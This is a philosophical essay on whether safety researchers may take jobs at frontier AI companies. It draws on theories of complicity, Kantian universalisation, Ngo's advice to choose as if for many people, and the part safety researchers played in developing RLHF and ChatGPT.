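Jonathan Glover discussed the same kind of scientist in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He is a consequentialist and thinks that an act which truly makes no difference to the outcome isn't wrong. But he thinks people claim far too easily that their acts make no difference. Even a hired killer could say that somebody else would always be willing to do the job.

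In Glover's best-known example, 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The bandits develop scruples, so the following week each takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit claims to have harmed nobody, although the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for their fraction of it, however imperceptible. He contrasts this with an election, which has a sharp threshold, so a vote that doesn't change the winner has no effect on the result.

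In a race to superintelligence, which company comes first is all or nothing, but the time left to prepare shrinks by degrees. If fifty recruits together shorten that time by a month, each has shortened it by about fourteen hours, even if nobody could detect the effect of any one of them. This answers the recruit who says "my contribution is too small to matter", but not the one who says "someone else would have contributed just as much", because in that case the month would have been lost anyway.

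Glover gives little weight to the question "what if everyone did that?". He relies on David Lyons's argument that the answer depends on how one describes the act. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the results would be terrible. But the scientist is actually choosing to accept such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. If everyone in that position accepted, there would be no more weapons research than before, and considering a single acceptance gives the same answer. Leaving other people's behaviour out of the description can change the answer, but Glover thinks doing so risks a much worse outcome. This is a good objection to versions of the question that compare outcomes. Kant's test also depends on the description, but the test is whether a plan would still work if everyone adopted it, so Lyons's argument doesn't automatically apply to it.

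Glover would rather the scientist considered side effects. Taking the job makes weapons research slightly more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion. Refusing on principle slightly improves the moral climate of science and lets him campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job planning to work as slowly as he can get away with, he will have to lie constantly, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover also describes "spirals", in which an effect feeds on itself, as when a small party's poor result discourages people from voting for it at the next election. Recruitment to AI companies could work like this if each respected person who joined made it easier for the next to decide to join.

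Glover admits that side effects won't always favour refusal. An obscure scientist may influence nobody by refusing, and may have a large family and no other prospects. This won't satisfy someone who wants an absolute prohibition, but Glover thinks such prohibitions are worse. He argues that they can rest only on intuition or authority. A list of them would have to cover weapons research, arms sales and much else, there would be no principle for deciding what goes on it, and a long enough list could forbid every way out of a disaster.

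He is also suspicious of a milder view, which he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle. In his Nobel lecture, Solzhenitsyn said that the lie might come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. People who follow this principle can agree that an act is wrong because of its results, but they insist that it also matters who brings those results about. Glover objects that they keep their own hands clean while other people suffer for it. He illustrates this with Dostoevsky's story of a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel tries to pull her out by an onion, the only thing she ever gave away. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

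Glover thinks we are right to admire many people who refuse to take part in evil, but that we easily confuse admiring them with agreeing with them. If Jim said that he simply couldn't bring himself to shoot, we would see a fine trait with too strong a hold on him. If he said that he had read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and so had to preserve his integrity, even though nineteen people would die, we would think of the onion. The second example is a bit unfair to Williams, given what he supposed about Jim. Glover's argument does count against anyone who turns down an AI job mainly to feel clean, and rather less against someone who refuses for the sake of the people the company endangers.

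### Complicity without making a difference

Glover ties wrongdoing to the difference a person makes, and the philosopher Christopher Kutz rejects that connection. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post on his work, says that most of us grow up assuming we are accountable for a harm only if our actions made a difference to it and we could have controlled whether it happened. In a large enough group, every member can truthfully deny having made a difference or having had control. Kutz's example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden, in which so many aircrew took part that no individual's contribution mattered to the outcome.

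Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, shows that the problem can arise even in small groups. Three people stab a victim, and any two of the wounds would have been fatal. Each attacker can say that the victim would have died without their wound. Lawson quotes Kutz's solution, the Complicity Principle, which holds people accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in it, regardless of the difference they make. To participate is to intend to do one's part in something the group does together. If two people plan a picnic and one buys the cheese while the other buys the wine, both are authors of the picnic, even though each is the sole author of their own purchase.

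Kutz (2000) argues in *Complicitous Accountability* that everyone who intentionally participates in a wrong is accountable in some form, though the appropriate response depends on their relation to the victims and to the others involved. If building the next frontier model is wrong, an engineer who trains it is clearly accountable. A safety researcher might say that they are trying to prevent a catastrophe and do not share the company's aim of building superintelligence first. This defence has some force, because Kutz requires the participants' goals to overlap, but it is weak for someone whose job is to make the next model fit for release. Lawson would reject it entirely, because he thinks knowing participation is enough for blame even if it has no causal effect. Carlsmith meets that condition, since he has described at length what he knows he is participating in.

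Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin are more permissive. Their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) begins with a young soldier in a war-torn country who asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and afterwards wondered whether her answer had made her complicit. In a précis of the book, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong that is causal or at least potentially causal. People who commit a wrong jointly are more than complicit, because each is a co-principal who bears full responsibility for it.

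Lepora and Goodin argue that a complicit person's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible they are for contributing, how much they contribute, and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. A safety researcher at a company they consider reckless scores very high on the badness of the wrong, and high on responsibility because they know what they are doing. But their contribution may be small, and they may share little of the company's purpose. These factors don't include any good the researcher does. Lepora and Goodin set a low threshold for complicity so that people will notice early that they have a case to answer, but they think some people can answer it. They write that complicity "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation", and Schindler is one of their examples.

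But a safety researcher might be a co-principal. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* applies the label to the lookout and getaway driver in a bank robbery, and to consultants who customise and install a biometric database that an oppressive regime will use to track innocent people. A researcher with "safety" in their job title might train a frontier model to follow instructions, which looks more like the consultants' work than Lepora's. Another might test finished models and warn the public about them, which is closer to Lepora's work.

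### Which of these objections need universal law

The objection about approval comes closest to Kant's test. A researcher might plan to join a company and push for change from inside, relying on respected outsiders to keep up the public pressure. If every respected critic did this, no such outsiders would be left. That is a contradiction in Korsgaard's practical sense, because the plan works only as long as others don't adopt it. A researcher whose plan doesn't depend on outside critics avoids the contradiction, though Glover's worry about making the work respectable would remain.

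A researcher whose maxim passes the test of universal law could still be complicit in a collective wrong. Kutz argues that Kantians and consequentialists both have difficulty with complicity, and it's easy to see why Kantians might. A bomber's maxim could be to carry out his assigned part of a raid in order to help win the war. The maxim would still work if every airman acted on it, and the raid needs them to, but the problem is what they jointly do to the people below.

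The argument from integrity is even further from Kant. Williams disliked Kantian moral theory and utilitarianism for much the same reason: both ask people to reason from an impersonal standpoint. George's reason for refusing comes from his own convictions, which another chemist may not share.

The objection to imposing risk without consent doesn't need universal law either, since it would apply even if there were only one AI company. It fits more naturally with Kant's formula about treating humanity as an end. One reply is that a researcher who lowers the chance of catastrophe improves everyone's odds, so nobody has grounds to complain. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) discuss this kind of justification in *The Paralysis Argument*, using a case from Frances Kamm. A community is thinking of buying an ambulance that cannot brake for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to more deaths among the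 patients on board. Everyone is as likely to be a patient as a pedestrian, so everyone's chance of survival may go up. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the community to use it.

If they are right, better odds for everyone aren't enough to make a deadly risk acceptable. But the intuition isn't very firm, and someone who expects to need an ambulance might not share it. The community would also be introducing a new danger, while the safety researcher hopes to reduce one that other people are creating.

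### Miller's and Ellen's case against AI company staff

In 2025 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller applied this kind of condemnation to AI companies in unusually harsh terms, calling for people to stigmatise those who lead, fund, lobby for or work in the industry. He included the companies' safety staff, whose work he regards as public relations. Part of his argument is that ordinary listeners will conclude the threat isn't real if someone says the industry is risking the lives of all our children but won't condemn the people doing it. He would let employees redeem themselves later by blowing the whistle and joining the fight against superintelligence.

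Miller also relies on the claim that a decade of friendly persuasion, including sending well-meaning people into the companies, hasn't worked. He allows that a few employees may be reducing the risk on balance. Neither point would matter to someone who thought the work was barred whatever its results. Another participant in the same discussion did take that strict view, saying that most people at the big AI companies are doing something deontologically prohibited. Some who agreed that the work was evil objected to calling the workers evil, because it would alienate people who might still change their minds. An alignment researcher at OpenAI replied that they worked there because they took the risk seriously.

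Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, first complained privately to the careers advisers at 80,000 Hours, whose job board was advertising posts at OpenAI and Anthropic. He went public nine months later, when little had changed. Some of the posts had nothing to do with safety, but Ellen is sceptical of the safety posts too. In other industries, he says, engineers make a machine safe by first narrowing down what it is for, who will use it and where. The frontier companies want systems that everyone can use for everything, so he expects that their safety staff will never catch up and will end up in largely ceremonial roles. Meanwhile the companies can point to the safety work to seem responsible, avoid stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers.

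A commenter replied that even a ceremonial role might be worth having, because an insider can see what the company is doing, talk to capabilities researchers over lunch, leave a written record of concerns, and blow the whistle if the company behaves recklessly enough. Ellen said that whistleblowing would give him some hope that safety staff were doing good on balance, but he asked when they would start, if not now. He would also support employees who managed to narrow what the systems are for. His complaint is therefore largely about ineffective harm mitigation. Effective safety staff could answer that complaint but not Lawson's, because he would hold them accountable for as long as the company's project was wrong.

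### The paralysis argument

A rule against risking other people's lives may forbid far more than working at an AI company. MacAskill and Mogensen show this with the example of a drive to the supermarket. The driver slightly delays many strangers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so who is born. That person then affects other people, including when they conceive their own children. Over the generations, the drive leads to many fatal road accidents that would not otherwise have happened, though as far as the driver can tell, it prevents just as many.

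The deaths and the rescues cancel out in expectation for a consequentialist, but not for a deontologist who thinks that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it or reasons to benefit people. Suppose a death one causes counts *k* times as much as a life one saves, with *k* > 1. A drive that causes *n* deaths and saves *n* lives then scores *n* − *kn*, which is less than zero. If the driver stays at home, just as many people may die or survive, but the driver merely allows it, so the two sides balance. The driver should therefore stay at home, and by the same reasoning should do as little as possible for the rest of their life. MacAskill and Mogensen find this absurd and treat it as a problem for constraints against doing harm. They favour avoiding it by accepting a very demanding duty to do good, focused on the long-term future.

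The argument came up in an online exchange about Anthropic. One participant suspected that the company was responsible for more than a million deaths in expectation, mostly from its AIs taking over or from someone stealing its algorithms or models. They said that anyone with a non-consequentialist aversion to causing harm should have a problem with working there. A 1 in 8,000 chance of killing everyone alive amounts to a million expected deaths, so the figure is modest by the standards of people who worry about AI. Another participant replied that this was just the paralysis argument. They later added that it was weaker than the usual version, because most employees only participate in a process that might cause deaths rather than causing them directly.

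The comparison with the supermarket is not very convincing. The driver has no idea how the trip might kill anyone and no more reason to expect deaths than rescues, whereas Anthropic's critic can say how the deaths would come about. MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that a deontologist can draw a principled line between foreseeable and unforeseeable harm, and they reject the suggestion that people may ignore any risk below some fixed probability. If the risk that a button will kill one person is just small enough to ignore, someone who learns that it might kill a million instead should clearly reconsider. But this makes the AI employee's position harder to defend, since even a small chance of killing billions would then matter a great deal.

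Whether participating in harm is less wrong than causing it depends on which account of complicity is right. For Kutz, participation is enough to make someone accountable, while Lepora and Goodin would usually blame a contributor less than a co-principal. MacAskill and Mogensen give a case that counts against excusing participants, in which an arms trader can sell weapons to a murderous dictator who would otherwise buy them from a less scrupulous competitor. Intuitively the trader should refuse, even though other people would do the killing and refusing would save nobody. This is awkward for anyone who defends their work on the grounds that someone else would otherwise do it. It would be less clear that the trader should refuse if the aim were to supply fewer weapons than the competitor would, which is closer to the safety researcher's position.

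Some deontologists allow a constraint to be broken when enough is at stake. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and Altruistic Longtermism* defends killing one person to save billions because the benefit is large enough relative to the harm. This exception is less useful to AI researchers, who may add to the same risk they are trying to reduce. Suppose a researcher who joins an AI company would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe by speeding up AI, and remove 0.3 points by making it safer. Weighing the two equally favours joining. But if harm one does counts five times as much as harm one prevents, the added risk counts as 0.5 points, which outweighs the 0.3 removed, and the researcher should stay away. The size of the catastrophe doesn't change this result, because it increases the harm done and the harm prevented in the same proportion.

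### Whether a bar depends on what the employee believes

Someone who replied to Alexander's essay in May 2026 argued that there can't be a general bar on supporting AI companies, since nobody would object to one that used AI to help puppies. The writer said the supposed bar applies to companies with a fair chance of causing extreme harm and, because deontologists care about intent, binds only people who believe the company is likely to cause such harm. Otherwise the bar would depend on the actual risks, which would make it consequentialist. In reply to a comment, the writer compared this to lying, since a person who repeats a falsehood they believe hasn't lied. On this reading, a critic who thinks an OpenAI employee underestimates the danger should argue about the danger instead of accusing the employee of breaking a moral rule.

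This seems right about some accusations, but it excuses people too easily. Lepora and Goodin hold contributors responsible for what they "could and should have known", and AI company staff have had plenty of chances to hear the warnings, some of them from their own chief executives. The commenter observed that rules are useful partly because they coordinate people who disagree, so a rule should bind people with a range of beliefs, including those who believe it gives the wrong answer this time. If the bar didn't apply to anyone who doubted the danger, employees would also have a reason not to look into it.

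Carlsmith can't use this excuse, since he sees a serious chance that Anthropic will help to cause a catastrophe. If that belief is enough to trigger the bar, he is breaking it because he has been honest about the risk, while a colleague who has never taken the risk seriously is not. That is an odd result, but the rule against lying also applies only to people who know the truth.

But Carlsmith also believes that his own work there will make a catastrophe less likely. If intent is what matters, he intends to reduce the harm and merely foresees what the company may do. One could therefore restrict the bar to people who believe their own presence makes things worse. Carlsmith would then be free to join, but so would anyone who judged that their joining would do more good than harm, and the bar would forbid almost nothing that marginal reasoning doesn't already forbid.

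## The case for choosing as if for many people

A researcher can accept marginal reasoning and still turn a job down if the choice should be treated as more than one person's. Richard Ngo, whose complaint that alignment research had mostly sped up AI prompted Sam Marks's reply, ends *What just happened?* (August 2026) with advice on how to decide, mainly that each person should choose as if for "a significantly wider range of people" than themselves.

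Ngo reaches this view by comparing the situation to a stock market bubble. An investor may think the whole market is overpriced and still plan to hold shares while they rise and sell just before they crash. Ngo says you should be very sceptical of anyone who offers to do this with your money, and he would treat many arguments about helping on the margin the same way. Both plans depend on predicting the actions of other people who are making nearly the same plan, and each person who acts on the plan makes the bubble bigger. Ngo accepts that someone could in principle get this right, but he doesn't trust himself, or almost anyone else in the field, to do it.

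Ngo says that someone who followed his principle would be much less likely to join or stay at an unethical organisation to mitigate harm, and much less likely to justify racing "because we're the good guys". They would also prefer research questions that reward deep investigation to shallower ones that seem to help on the margin, some of which do harm if too many people take them up. Ngo advises people to err towards using the principle too much. They may miss some chances to do good, but others will find them easier to trust.

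Ngo also calls the principle "quite blunt", especially for people whose situations are fairly unusual. For complicated decisions he adds a second rule, that people should say publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, and then either admit it when one turns out false or announce that their reasons have changed. He says that if Dario Amodei had talked openly about intending Anthropic not to advance capabilities, the company's employees and the rest of the field would have found it much easier to respond when it started advancing them.

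"Significantly wider" could mean ten people or ten thousand. A commenter on an earlier essay by Ngo, also called *What just happened?*, agreed that safety people had been too ready to treat dangerous developments as inevitable and then help them along. But the commenter didn't think people should go as far as refusing to use ChatGPT, or dismissing superintelligence as hype in the hope of bursting the AI bubble, and wanted a principled place to draw the line. Ngo's principle doesn't provide one, because it doesn't specify how much people should multiply the effects of their choice. The right amount depends heavily on which of his reasons for the principle one accepts.

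### Ngo's six reasons

Ngo lists six considerations in favour of the principle, a line or two each, and they are of quite different kinds.

Ngo first argues that a person who turns down a job helps to establish a norm of turning down such jobs, and that people in a field with norms like that can trust one another more. For this to work, others have to notice the refusal and think better of the person for it. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, argued in the comments that they mostly don't. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them a scratchpad to think in, and deliberately wrote nothing up. He says the group got roughly no credit for this, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He added that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Ngo's examples of integrity, is admired for the way he left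 OpenAI, and that a more far-sighted Kokotajlo who had never joined would have struggled to get noticed. Ngo answered that a small group of people who give credit for steps not taken would be enough to start with, because a few leaders who do this well make it easier for everyone else. That may be right, but until such a group exists, most refusals won't establish a norm.

Other people may also copy a choice, either because they trust the person's judgement or because the person has made it more respectable. Glover had the same worry about weapons research. There is decent evidence that people in AI safety copy one another. One commenter described how Redwood Research took up "control" (safeguards meant to work even if an AI is trying to get round them) for reasons specific to its own situation. Many junior researchers followed without understanding those reasons and, in the commenter's opinion,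 "kinda wasted their time". Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2016 for studying how to align AI systems built with roughly existing methods. In *Prosaic AI alignment*, Morgan S (2026) writes that this approach became the field's default, although people no longer remembered Christiano's case for it. So someone like Carlsmith should expect imitators, though an unknown engineer who starts work on the same day as thirty others probably shouldn't.

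Norms and imitation are both effects of one person's choice, so ordinary marginal reasoning can already include them. A researcher who leaves them out has miscalculated the marginal effect of their choice.

Ngo suggests that other people's decisions are "logically correlated" with one's own. This could hold even if nobody heard about the choice, because people with similar training have read the same essays and are weighing the same arguments. It requires them to reason alike when making the choice, and a shared opinion that AI is dangerous may not be enough. The link is weaker for someone who decides on grounds few others have, such as an unusual role or a sick parent in another city. For an evidential theorist it also disappears, as it did for the voter, once the researcher knows what the others have decided. One commenter thought that Ngo overestimates how correlated people's decisions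 currently are, and that humans can ignore the correlation with little harm. Elsewhere in the comments, Ngo says he means something much broader than logical correlation, which includes setting norms and deciding who counts as part of one's coalition.

Ngo also suggests that being right about one problem, such as the risk from AI, goes with being right about others, so a person who saw the risk early may have far more impact than most. The "many people" are figurative here, since one researcher does the work of several. He says that people who think clearly enough to take alignment seriously have produced orders of magnitude more progress in capabilities than equally clever mainstream researchers, even when they weren't trying to. The history he recounts offers some support. Around 2018 Amodei wrote a long, unreleased document arguing that sheer computing power would take AI most of the way.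 In 2019 Jan Leike, then on DeepMind's safety team, gave a talk predicting human-level AI in about six years, a date almost nobody else there took seriously. Both were too optimistic about the date, but they were much closer than their colleagues to the truth about the direction.

But if Ngo is right about what happened next, these people were right about scaling but not about whether their own work would reduce the risk. A researcher with a good record of predicting AI progress has reason to expect their work to have a large effect, but much less reason to be confident that the effect will be good.

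Another reason is precautionary. Ngo thinks it is worse to underestimate one's influence than to overestimate it, because a person who underestimates it is making a more important decision than they realise. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that their choice affects only themselves and a 10 per cent chance that it brings 99 other people along. On average the choice affects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 people, and over nine-tenths of that comes from the unlikely case, so that case deserves a lot of thought. But wrongly refusing a job is also a bigger loss if 99 others refuse too, so precaution favours refusing only if joining could do much more harm than refusing could.

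Ngo's last consideration is the only Kantian one, and he gives it a single line about "intuitions" in favour of universalisability. It doesn't depend on influence or correlation, so Kant's test would apply even to a researcher whose choice nobody will ever learn of and whose reasoning resembles no one else's. The test is stricter than Ngo's principle in that it covers everyone in the same position, while Ngo considers only a wider range of people. But it is also looser, because on Korsgaard's reading it rules out only plans that would defeat their own purpose if everyone adopted them.

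Ngo doesn't say how much weight each reason carries, and adding them up could count the same person twice. If a colleague would have joined anyway because they think like the researcher, the researcher can't also count that colleague as someone who followed their example.

### One joiner and twenty-six

An invented example shows how much the choice of reason matters. Suppose that if *k* safety researchers join a company, they do 10*k* − *k*²/2 units of net good in total. Each does 10 units of useful work, but as their number grows they jointly speed the company up, improve its reputation and drain talent from everywhere else. The total is 9.5 for one researcher, peaks at 50 for ten, falls to zero for twenty and is negative for more than twenty.

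Marginal reasoning works here as long as people know how many others have joined. If *m* others have already joined, one more adds 9.5 − *m*, so the tenth researcher should accept (+0.5) and the eleventh should refuse (−0.5). The reasoning goes wrong when many people decide at about the same time and each assumes that hardly anyone else will join.

Now suppose that 500 similar people have offers. To keep things simple, a researcher believes that none of them will join if she stays out, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of joining if she goes in. If she joins, she should expect 25 others to do the same. A group of 26 is worth 260 − 338 = −78. The job that looked like a gain of 9.5 now looks like a large loss. (If the 500 decide independently of one another, the average result is closer to −90, because groups larger than 26 lose more than smaller groups save.)

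This result depends on the five percentage points. If her choice were associated with a rise of only one point, she would expect a group of six, worth 42, and joining would look over four times as good as when she considered only herself. The value turns negative at about 3.6 points. I doubt anyone could tell a one-point link from a five-point link by introspection, or by any survey the field is likely to run.

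A causal decision theorist objects to the step from one joiner to 26. On this view, the other 25 count only if her joining causes them to join, through her example or through the norms she helps to set. If 25 others are about to join anyway, her joining makes things worse by 15.5 units, and if none are, it does 9.5 units of good, whatever her choice is evidence of. Refusing in order to avoid bad news about the others would be like taking the vitamins that are correlated with healthy kidneys but don't cause them. One person's example is unlikely to shift the probability of joining by five percentage points for each of 500 people, though a few well-known researchers might manage it.

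Some of the argument holds even for the causal theorist, because she can treat her own inclination as evidence of what others will do before she acts on it. If she finds the case for accepting very persuasive, other people with the same background probably do too, so she should raise her estimate of how many will accept. Once that estimate passes nine or ten, she has an ordinary causal reason to decline.

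The causal view also has a practical argument in its favour. One commenter pointed out that people who worry about fooling themselves, as Ngo does, ought to prefer standard methods that others can check. Theories that give weight to correlation are harder to define precisely.

### Hofstadter's superrational players

Douglas Hofstadter made the best-known argument for choosing as one of many similar people in a 1983 column in *Scientific American*. He reasoned that if a problem has a right answer, all rational players will find it, so they will all choose the same thing. Each should therefore make the choice that is best if everyone makes it. He called this "superrationality".

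He tried it out by writing to twenty friends and asking each to make a single choice, to cooperate or defect, that would apply against all nineteen others. Two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. If everyone cooperated, each would earn $57, and if everyone defected, each would earn $19. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors made $43 each and the cooperators $15. The twenty friends chose differently even though they had all read the same letter, so a safety researcher should hesitate before assuming that 500 others will reason the same way.

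Hofstadter also described a case in which the superrational answer is for only some people to act. A rich eccentric offers a fortune to one of twenty people, provided that exactly one of them sends a telegram by the next day. If all twenty send one, or none do, nobody wins. The players cannot talk to each other, so the best each can do is roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on one particular number. That gives about a 38 per cent chance that exactly one telegram arrives.

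The 500 researchers are in a similar position. If they all reason alike and all refuse, they get nothing, whereas ten of them inside the company would be worth 50. If each joined with a probability of about 2 per cent, the average result would be about 45. Superrational researchers would therefore want a lottery or, better still, to discuss which ten should join. Ngo's advice to stay out makes more sense if one thinks too many have already joined.

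### Safety researchers and the first chatbots

Ngo's main evidence that these decisions go together is how deeply safety people were involved in all three of the ChatGPT-like systems developed in 2022, at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He called this the best single example when a commenter asked what he meant by other people's choices being entangled with one's own.

All three companies used reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers and say which they prefer, and the developers then train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. Christiano, Leike, Amodei and Geoffrey Irving worked on it early on. According to *What just happened?*, Christiano, Leike and Irving justified the work as a first step towards scalable oversight, the problem that Marks's team works on. The first experiments taught agents simple behaviours in toy environments. Later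 ones used language models and led to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that was much better at following instructions.

Amodei was pushing OpenAI to build larger language models, GPT-2 and then GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety researchers needed stronger models to work with. By 2021 OpenAI's John Schulman was working on WebGPT, which could browse the internet. Ngo, who joined OpenAI that year, remembers Schulman presenting this as an alignment project, roughly because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. ChatGPT, which someone on the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", used techniques from InstructGPT and, as he understands it, much of WebGPT's code.

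DeepMind's senior scientists had expected to reach general intelligence by training agents in virtual worlds, and paid little attention to GPT-2. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, Irving made the decisive difference when he arrived from OpenAI and told his new colleagues to up their game. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has said he didn't expect the method to work.

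Anthropic's first paper described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". Ngo finds this absurd, since the company had to invent the assistant to have something to align. But he credits Anthropic for not releasing its chatbot, Claude, before ChatGPT came out.

ChatGPT's launch brought many billions of dollars into AI. Ngo doesn't remember how the team justified the launch in terms of safety, but he expects they thought someone else would do it if they didn't. The obvious candidates were at DeepMind and Anthropic, where researchers who also said they were motivated by alignment were telling themselves the same thing. He calls this "a colossal coordination failure" at the very least. In the earlier essay, he used the phrase "jumping down the slippery slope" for the general pattern, in which people consider an outcome so inevitable that their own contribution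 hardly matters, and end up contributing a great deal.

This is good evidence against a lazy use of replaceability, but it is less clear which of Ngo's reasons it supports. Much of the link between the three efforts was causal, rather than the result of like-minded people deciding independently. Irving had worked at OpenAI before he warned DeepMind about it, and Anthropic's founders had also come from OpenAI. Researchers also disagreed openly. A commenter who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalled telling everyone involved in WebGPT that the honesty argument for it was obviously no good, and did not work on the project. The commenter had also urged an open research group, EleutherAI, not to publicise the trick of getting models to reason step by step, but now doubts that urging them made any difference.

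Many people outside AI safety were also working on language models. One commenter listed Google Brain, Facebook's AI lab, NVIDIA and the universities, all of which would have continued more slowly without the safety researchers. Google had already announced its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021. Ngo himself rejects the journalist Karen Hao's claim that such systems could only have come from OpenAI, because he thinks she underrates the steady improvement in computer hardware. So someone else would probably have built them eventually, but that is little help in estimating when. A commenter who thinks Ngo exaggerates put the safety community's total acceleration of AI at two to four years at most, which is far longer than the few days' difference that can decide whether an individual researcher should take a job.

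### Corrections, and Christiano's defence

Ngo got at least one person's choices wrong. He originally contrasted outsiders who kept dangerous findings to themselves with Amodei, who he said was unwilling to hold back even the "scaling laws" paper. That paper showed how predictably language models improve with size and computing power. A commenter replied that OpenAI had held it back for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo explained that he had based the claim on Amodei's role as senior author and team leader. He retracted it, though he still found it odd that a paper could come out against its team leader's wishes. He also corrects Mallaby, who lists Christiano among those in favour of scaling up GPT-2. Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported it.

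Christiano has defended his work on human feedback by arguing that it wasn't very important to ChatGPT, which would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. He also argues that avoiding the technique would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, so progress would have come later but more abruptly.

Ngo counters with OpenAI's own results, in which human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. Ngo takes it that OpenAI had already trained the larger model on good examples, and his argument depends on this because Christiano was comparing human feedback with that kind of training. Ngo also cites Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which he says had no training from human feedback and behaved erratically in public.

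The first of these points is weaker than it looked. Beth Barnes, another researcher, told Ngo that the small model had probably learned to please those particular raters. When a commenter pressed him, Ngo accepted that allowing for this could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down". He still objects that Christiano had co-written a paper reporting enormous effects and then left it out of his account, but that objection is about Christiano's candour and isn't evidence of how much the technique mattered.

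Marks thinks Christiano's arguments mostly hold up. In his view, researchers had to try human feedback before more elaborate methods, such as having two AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. Otherwise, if debate had seemed to work, nobody could have told whether the debating had helped or only the human ratings had. Another commenter pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, had praised work of this kind at the time. The praise turned out to be for a follow-up paper on summarising text, mainly because it measured how the method fails when pushed too far. Ngo was still surprised, and moved a little towards thinking that the research had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

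Even if Christiano is right about ChatGPT, he is removing only one ingredient and leaving the others in place. Amodei could make the same argument about scaling, and Schulman about WebGPT. Ngo calls a similar habit in arguments about the pace of AI the "bottleneck of the gaps". People speed up one input and assume that another will limit overall progress, but the supposed limit is always whatever safety people haven't yet found a reason to work on. He mentions algorithms, investment, public awareness, and visas for AI researchers moving to the United States. OpenAI might well have launched something much like ChatGPT in 2022 without human feedback, but without everything that safety-motivated researchers had contributed by then, it probably would not have had a chatbot to launch.

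## Which rule is being tested

A researcher who takes a safety job at an AI company is also working for a company they think is dangerous, perhaps keeping someone worse out of the job, earning a good salary, and moving to San Francisco. Kant's test applies to a maxim, and the result can depend on which of these facts the maxim mentions.

Elizabeth Anscombe thought this was a serious flaw in Kant's rule. In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), she complained that it never occurred to him that someone might describe a lie as anything but just a lie, such as a lie told in particular circumstances. She called his rule "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description". Without them, a person who wants the job can add details until the maxim fits nobody else, then will it as a universal law. A critic can also cheat by leaving details out, for example by describing a surgeon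 as someone who cuts people open for money.

In "Consistency in Action" (1985), Onora O'Neill argues that a maxim is the underlying principle that guides a person's more specific intentions, not just any true description of what they do. A host whose maxim is to make a visitor welcome may offer coffee, but would offer something else to a visitor who disliked it. To find the maxim behind accepting a job offer, one can change a fact and ask whether the researcher would still go. If they would have taken the same San Francisco post in London, the location isn't part of the maxim. If they wouldn't have taken it at half the salary, the money probably is. This test is difficult to apply because, as O'Neill accepts, people are often wrong about their own maxims.

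Barbara Herman argues in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993) that people come to Kant's test with "rules of moral salience", learned in their moral upbringing, which pick out the features of a situation that need moral attention. A researcher who described the offer without mentioning that the company might kill everyone would have failed before applying the test. Herman's answer therefore limits how much people can leave out, whereas O'Neill's is a limit on what they can add. But Kant's test can't settle disagreements about which features matter, such as when one AI safety researcher calls a project "alignment" and another calls it "capabilities".

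### Four maxims for the same offer

Suppose a researcher is offered a safety post at a frontier company and believes, as Carlsmith does of Anthropic, that the company might cause a catastrophe. The researcher could accept on any of these maxims:

- Work for a company that may cause a catastrophe.
- Take a safety post there if a less careful person would otherwise have it.
- Take the post while publicly stating my disagreements and the conditions on which I will leave.
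- Take the post because I am unusually trustworthy.

The maxim "Work for a company that may cause a catastrophe" includes no purpose, so universalising it can't defeat one. If the purpose is to earn a good living, there is no contradiction in conception, because the companies would still pay salaries if everyone with an offer accepted. There is probably a contradiction in the will, because nearly everything else the researcher wants requires that the catastrophe not happen, but this depends on what benefits they expect from taking the risk. A commenter on *What just happened?* observed that many people who worry about AI also want cancer cured and poverty ended, and see no other way to get these things soon. They might be able to will that everyone join in. Carlsmith couldn't, since he doesn't think the benefits currently justify the risk. But he could fairly say that this isn't his maxim,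 because he would turn down most jobs at such a company.

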